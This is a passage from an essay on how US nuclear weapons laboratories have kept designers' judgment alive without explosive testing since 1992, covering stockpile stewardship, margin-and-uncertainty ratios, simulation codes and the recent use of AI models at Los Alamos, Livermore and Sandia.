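Models trained on the public record did poorly at predicting the preferences of AI safety researchers, even though those researchers publish a great deal and often argue in public. Weapons laboratories keep their reports secret, and their designers express much of their judgment in meetings that outsiders can't attend. A model trained on public material should therefore be worse at reproducing a weapons designer's judgment than an AI safety researcher's, unless the decision depends on ordinary physics or engineering.

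It would also be harder to tell when the model was wrong. A version of *TASTE* for weapons design would require several designers to compare proposals, and enough of the results would have to be published to be useful. A government has good reasons to forbid both. A new programme with no experienced designers couldn't run the test because it would have nobody to mark the answers.

Local standards can be hard for AI models to meet even in an organisation that works openly. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research group that publishes most of its work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The result doesn't show which skills the models lacked, but a weapons laboratory's standards would presumably be at least as hard for an outsider to guess.

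A laboratory that already has designers is in a much better position. It can connect a model to its own archive, as Los Alamos has done with Terrier, and in principle it could record its design reviews and let the model learn from them. Young designers could then ask the model why their predecessors had worried about one change and ignored another, and senior designers could tell them when its answer was wrong. AI may therefore do more to preserve judgment in such a laboratory than to create it in one without designers.

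How much the need for experienced designers hinders a new nuclear state depends on what the state wants. Designers with ten years' experience matter most to a country that wants to refine an advanced weapon or vouch for an old one it can no longer test. A first, basic weapon needs less of their judgment, as the Nth Country Experiment suggested, and nobody at Los Alamos in 1945 had ten years' experience designing bombs.

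## Simulation in place of nuclear tests

Weapons designers used to check their judgment by predicting the results of nuclear tests. Since 1992, American designers have had to vouch for the country's weapons without explosive tests, under a programme called stockpile stewardship. The programme is the largest attempt yet to replace judgment learned from tests with methods that people can write down.

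### What stopped in 1992

On 23 September 1992, Los Alamos conducted a test in Nevada called Divider, the last of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests. Congress had voted to suspend testing, and the laboratories left other experiments at the site unfinished.

*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) is the fullest account of the anthropologist Laura McNamara's years of fieldwork at Los Alamos. The weapons laboratories had never proved a weapon's reliability by repeating the same test many times, as a car maker does with brakes. A complicated test could cost tens of millions of dollars and occupy hundreds of people, and the laboratories were usually busy with the next weapon anyway. Military planners trusted the weapons mainly because the same experts had made so many others that worked. The end of testing therefore removed the main evidence of the experts' skill. One senior designer asked, "who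 certifies the experts, and in the future, who will certify their replacements?"

The experts' job also got harder. According to McNamara's *Representing Time* (2002), the United States usually replaced a weapon after 15 to 20 years during the Cold War, and the average age of the stockpile never exceeded 15 years. In 1992 the government also cancelled its orders for new weapons, so the old ones would stay in service indefinitely and designers would have to judge more and more small changes in them.

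The laboratories insisted in the 1980s that they needed nuclear tests. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who studied Livermore, describes how they changed their minds. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, made the laboratories' directors argue their case before three physicists who favoured a test ban. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the stockpile reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources as before. Both positions suited the laboratories' budgets, so their managers' statements about needing tests are weak evidence either way.

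### What took over

Stewardship has four main parts. Computer programs called simulation codes took over much of the work of predicting how a weapon would behave. The laboratories built large machines for experiments without a nuclear explosion, including the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. In a programme called surveillance, technicians take some weapons out of the stockpile each year and examine them for signs of ageing. The laboratories' directors also report every year on whether each type of weapon is still safe and reliable, and whether they need a nuclear test to be sure. Stewardship cost about $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion by 2015.

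Ray Kidder, a Livermore designer who had publicly disagreed with his laboratory about testing, proposed a simpler approach, which was to replace old weapons with identical copies of designs that had already worked. Gusterson says this is closer to what Russia does. Nobody would have to decide whether a change mattered, because in principle nothing would change. Under stewardship, by contrast, weapons change a little each time the laboratories refurbish them, and experts vouch for the result.

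Kidder's plan would have needed factories that could make exact copies, and Fogbank shows that a factory can change something important without anyone there noticing. But he was right that deliberate changes require more expert judgment. The United States chose the approach that relied more on that judgment just after it had ended the nuclear tests that checked it.

### A margin and its uncertainty

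In the early 2000s, Los Alamos and Livermore began to express their confidence in a weapon as a ratio, using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each thing that could make the weapon fail, they estimate the margin, M, which is how far the weapon is from failing, and divide it by U, the uncertainty in that estimate.

A footbridge works as an example, with invented numbers. An engineer calculates that the bridge can carry 50 tonnes. The heaviest crowd that could fit on it weighs 30 tonnes, so the margin is 20. She thinks her calculation could be wrong by up to 8 tonnes:

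M/U = 20/8 = 2.5

If the ratio is above 1, the bridge should hold even if her estimate is off by as much as she thinks possible. She would want it well above 1, in case she has underestimated the uncertainty.

Then a colleague who has worked on bridges near the sea asks about hidden rust, which could make the estimate wrong by another 15 tonnes. If the two errors are independent, they are unlikely to both be at their worst, and engineers often combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the same cause could produce both, adding them is safer.

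| What the engineers assume | Uncertainty (tonnes) | M/U |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden rust | 8 | 2.5 |
| Possible rust, unrelated errors | 17 | 1.2 |
| Possible rust, related errors | 23 | 0.9 |

The bridge is the same in every row. The first engineer calculated correctly, but she didn't know to ask about rust. Once her colleague had asked, they still had to choose how to combine the errors, and that choice determined whether the ratio was above or below 1.

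Weapons scientists face the same choices. A 2006 review of the method by the GAO, Congress's auditor, described how the laboratories were drawing up a "watch list" of the factors most critical to each weapon, which means someone has to decide what to include. The GAO also cited an earlier review that found that people in the programme disagreed about what the method was and how it worked in practice.

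Still, the method makes some tacit knowledge explicit. A designer who once could say only that a change worried him now has to say which factor worries him and how much, so a younger colleague can see his reasons and challenge them. This works for relational tacit knowledge, but less well for a danger nobody has thought of. For example, no watch list from 2000 could have included the impurity in Fogbank.

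### Whether successors would trust the codes

The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed feared that their successors would trust the codes too much. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a code was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced that his judgment was excellent. Older designers had seen the codes make wrong predictions, which had taught them when to be suspicious.

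By one estimate, 10 to 30% of American nuclear tests served to check computer codes. That would be 100 to 300 explosions, so today's programmers have many real results to compare their calculations with. But designers also seem to have thought the codes needed that much checking when they could still test.

Livermore's laser provided a rare public test of codes' predictions about something nobody had done before. Its former director expected it to reach ignition, when a fusion experiment releases more energy than the laser puts in, by late 2012. That year the Department of Energy complained that the experiments were producing less energy than the codes had predicted. Livermore reached ignition in December 2022, ten years late.

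The codes should do better with an old weapon than with a new kind of experiment, because the weapon's design has been tested. The laser's history still partly supports the older designers, since capable people with excellent computers were wrong for years. It also shows that staff can learn when to doubt a code without a nuclear test, as long as another experiment can prove the code wrong.

Benjamin Sims, the Los Alamos sociologist, found that younger staff knew the codes' limits. That makes the drunk driver look like a caricature, but Sims's evidence shares a weakness with the older designers', since it comes largely from people describing their own work. To find out which generation had better judgment, someone would have to ask both to predict the result of a nuclear test and then carry out the test.

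By 2006 the laboratories were confident enough to plan a new weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which they intended to certify without a nuclear test. Congress later stopped funding the program.

### What the old weapons taught

Sims also found that surveillance had created new tacit knowledge. Few weapons before 1992 stayed in service long enough to get very old, so designers who retired that year could not have taught anyone to recognise ordinary ageing by feel. Someone who has spent years taking apart weapons from the 1980s presumably has that feel, and may notice an odd part before she can say what is odd about it.

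Stockpile surveillance complicates the idea of uninvention, because a community can gain one kind of judgment while it loses another. But the new kind depends on having old weapons to examine, so it would disappear with them. It would also be of little use to a country building its first bomb.

Experiments on ageing have also produced explicit knowledge, but it hasn't ended the arguments. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the laboratories' research and concluded that the plutonium in most types of weapon would last at least a century. In 2019 JASON asked for more research and recommended that the country resume making plutonium pits, the cores of the weapons, as soon as possible.

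Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse the NNSA, the agency responsible for the warheads, of cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists say doesn't exist. They are critics of the programme, and the NNSA also wants pits for new warheads, a reason unrelated to ageing. But people who accept the same measurements can still disagree about how much remaining doubt is acceptable, and measuring more plutonium won't settle that disagreement.

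### Saving what the testers knew

Many of the people who had run tests soon left. Between 1993 and 1996, more than 400 scientists and engineers left Los Alamos's weapons programmes and about 115 joined, according to a commission that Congress set up to study the loss of expertise. The commission criticised the Department of Energy for having no proper plan to replace them.

*TRUTH is Generated HERE* describes three ways the laboratories tried to save what these people knew. They collected drawings, memos, reports and the inputs to old simulations. They interviewed people whose knowledge seemed unique, and they ran training courses for newcomers. In 1999 a former test engineer showed a group of novices round an abandoned test rack in Nevada and explained what used to happen there.

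The study questions much of this for treating knowledge as a commodity that one person can hand over and another can store. On a tour of rusting equipment, newcomers could learn what people did on a test, but they couldn't practise doing it. An engineer whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of tests asked, "how do you save a dying culture?"

Yet the study also found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" fourteen years after the last test. Many of the most experienced people had gone, but nobody was openly challenging the credibility of the American arsenal. This counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi, who had wondered how long confidence would survive without tests, although confidence can survive without being justified. Fourteen years was also too short to test their argument properly, since many people with test experience were still at work. Someone who was 30 at the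 time of Divider is 64 in 2026, so only now are the laboratories about to have to manage without anyone who has that experience.

### AI models at the weapons laboratories

The laboratories have started to use AI models just as this generation retires. In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model (the numbers that determine how it responds), according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that Livermore and Sandia can also use. The laboratory listed studying plutonium ageing among Venado's uses, and the NNSA said it was using its computers to support AI that analysed measurements and helped to plan experiments.

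Scientists type questions to the model from their desks, as they would with any chatbot. Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on it. He also said the laboratory could give a simulated weapon any "disease" it liked and blow it up a thousand different ways. The laboratory had simulation codes for this long before it had a chatbot, and Vox doesn't make clear how much of the work the AI model does.

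The old test results have become more valuable. The Genesis Mission, a White House programme led by the Department of Energy, applies AI to research. In *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, Scoles (2026) counts seven challenges on nuclear weapons and national security among the first 26 that the department published. One aim is to have AI search the archive of classified experiments and weapons tests. For a young designer, that could replace part of a retired colleague's memory. But a report may give a result without mentioning that the people who measured it doubted it.

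Siva Rajamanickam, a researcher at Sandia, says in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) that ordinary commercial models "often fall short" on the NNSA's questions because they haven't had access to its specialised data. He led a project to train a shared model, called Chandler. The three laboratories can't easily share their data even with one another, so each trained a copy on its own data and sent the others only the updated weights. Software averaged the three sets of weights, and the laboratories trained the result again. Chandler is only a prototype, and the researchers are still working on how to stop such a model from memorising and repeating the data.

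Rajamanickam had a project to promote, and the article gives no test scores. Still, his remark is some of the best public evidence of what commercial models lack, because he works with people who can compare the models' answers with classified records.

The most detailed public example of AI in design work is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Scientists designed it with the help of a commercial AI model and 3D-printed it. NNSA (2026) says this was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing, but doesn't explain how it calculated either figure. In May 2026 the team dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over Utah, and both flights succeeded. Aires Tide contains no warhead, so its designers could test it by dropping it. Warhead designers can't test a warhead by detonating it, so the vehicle's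 success doesn't show that AI could replace their judgment.

### What remains with people

Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, says that Aires Tide kept "human judgment firmly at the center". In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) writes that AI may help decision-makers but will never take over their judgment or responsibility, and that only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons.

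These statements make clear who is responsible but include little about who needs to know what. A director could sign the yearly assessment after a model had suggested what to put on the watch list, estimated the uncertainties and summarised the old tests. He would be accountable for all of it but could judge it only if he or his staff could have done much of the work themselves.

Junior scientists used to learn by doing routine work for senior ones, and AI can now do more of that work. Some people at Los Alamos are worried about this. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that "we need to be intentional about how we train the next generation". His concern is consistent with the trials in which students who let AI do their exercises did worse once they no longer had it. The laboratories could end up with models that preserve more of the testers'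 knowledge than any archive did, but with fewer young people who can tell when the models are wrong.

The NNSA's plans would make that ability more important. Williams wants to use AI to improve warhead designs and to produce new kinds of weapon quickly enough to influence what other countries do. The further a new design departs from anything the United States has tested, the less the old test results apply to it, and the more its designers will have to rely on codes and on their sense of when to doubt those codes.

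### A newcomer without the archive

Stockpile stewardship shows that people can codify a good deal of the judgment that once seemed to depend on tests. By its own yearly assessments, the United States has kept its weapons reliable for more than thirty years, while most of the people who tested them retired. This suggests that a test ban alone would not make the skill fade.

But the people who wrote the methods down had run the tests. They knew which of their codes' predictions had failed, and they left their successors more than 1,000 results to check new codes against. They also had billions of dollars a year and old weapons to take apart. A new programme could buy fast computers and ask a public model to explain how engineers divide a margin by its uncertainty. But neither the programme nor the model would have an archive of test results to show whether the programme's estimates of uncertainty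 were any good.

A new programme might not need as much certainty as the American one. American scientists have to vouch for refined weapons to a very high standard, but the first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all worked without anything like American stockpile stewardship. A newcomer could also run its own tests, as North Korea did six times between 2006 and 2017. The first explosion was much weaker than North Korea had told China to expect, which gave its designers something to learn from. Other countries detected all six tests, however, so a government that wanted to keep its programme secret would have to do without them. Its designers would then have no good way to find out whether their codes, or an AI model's advice, were wrong.
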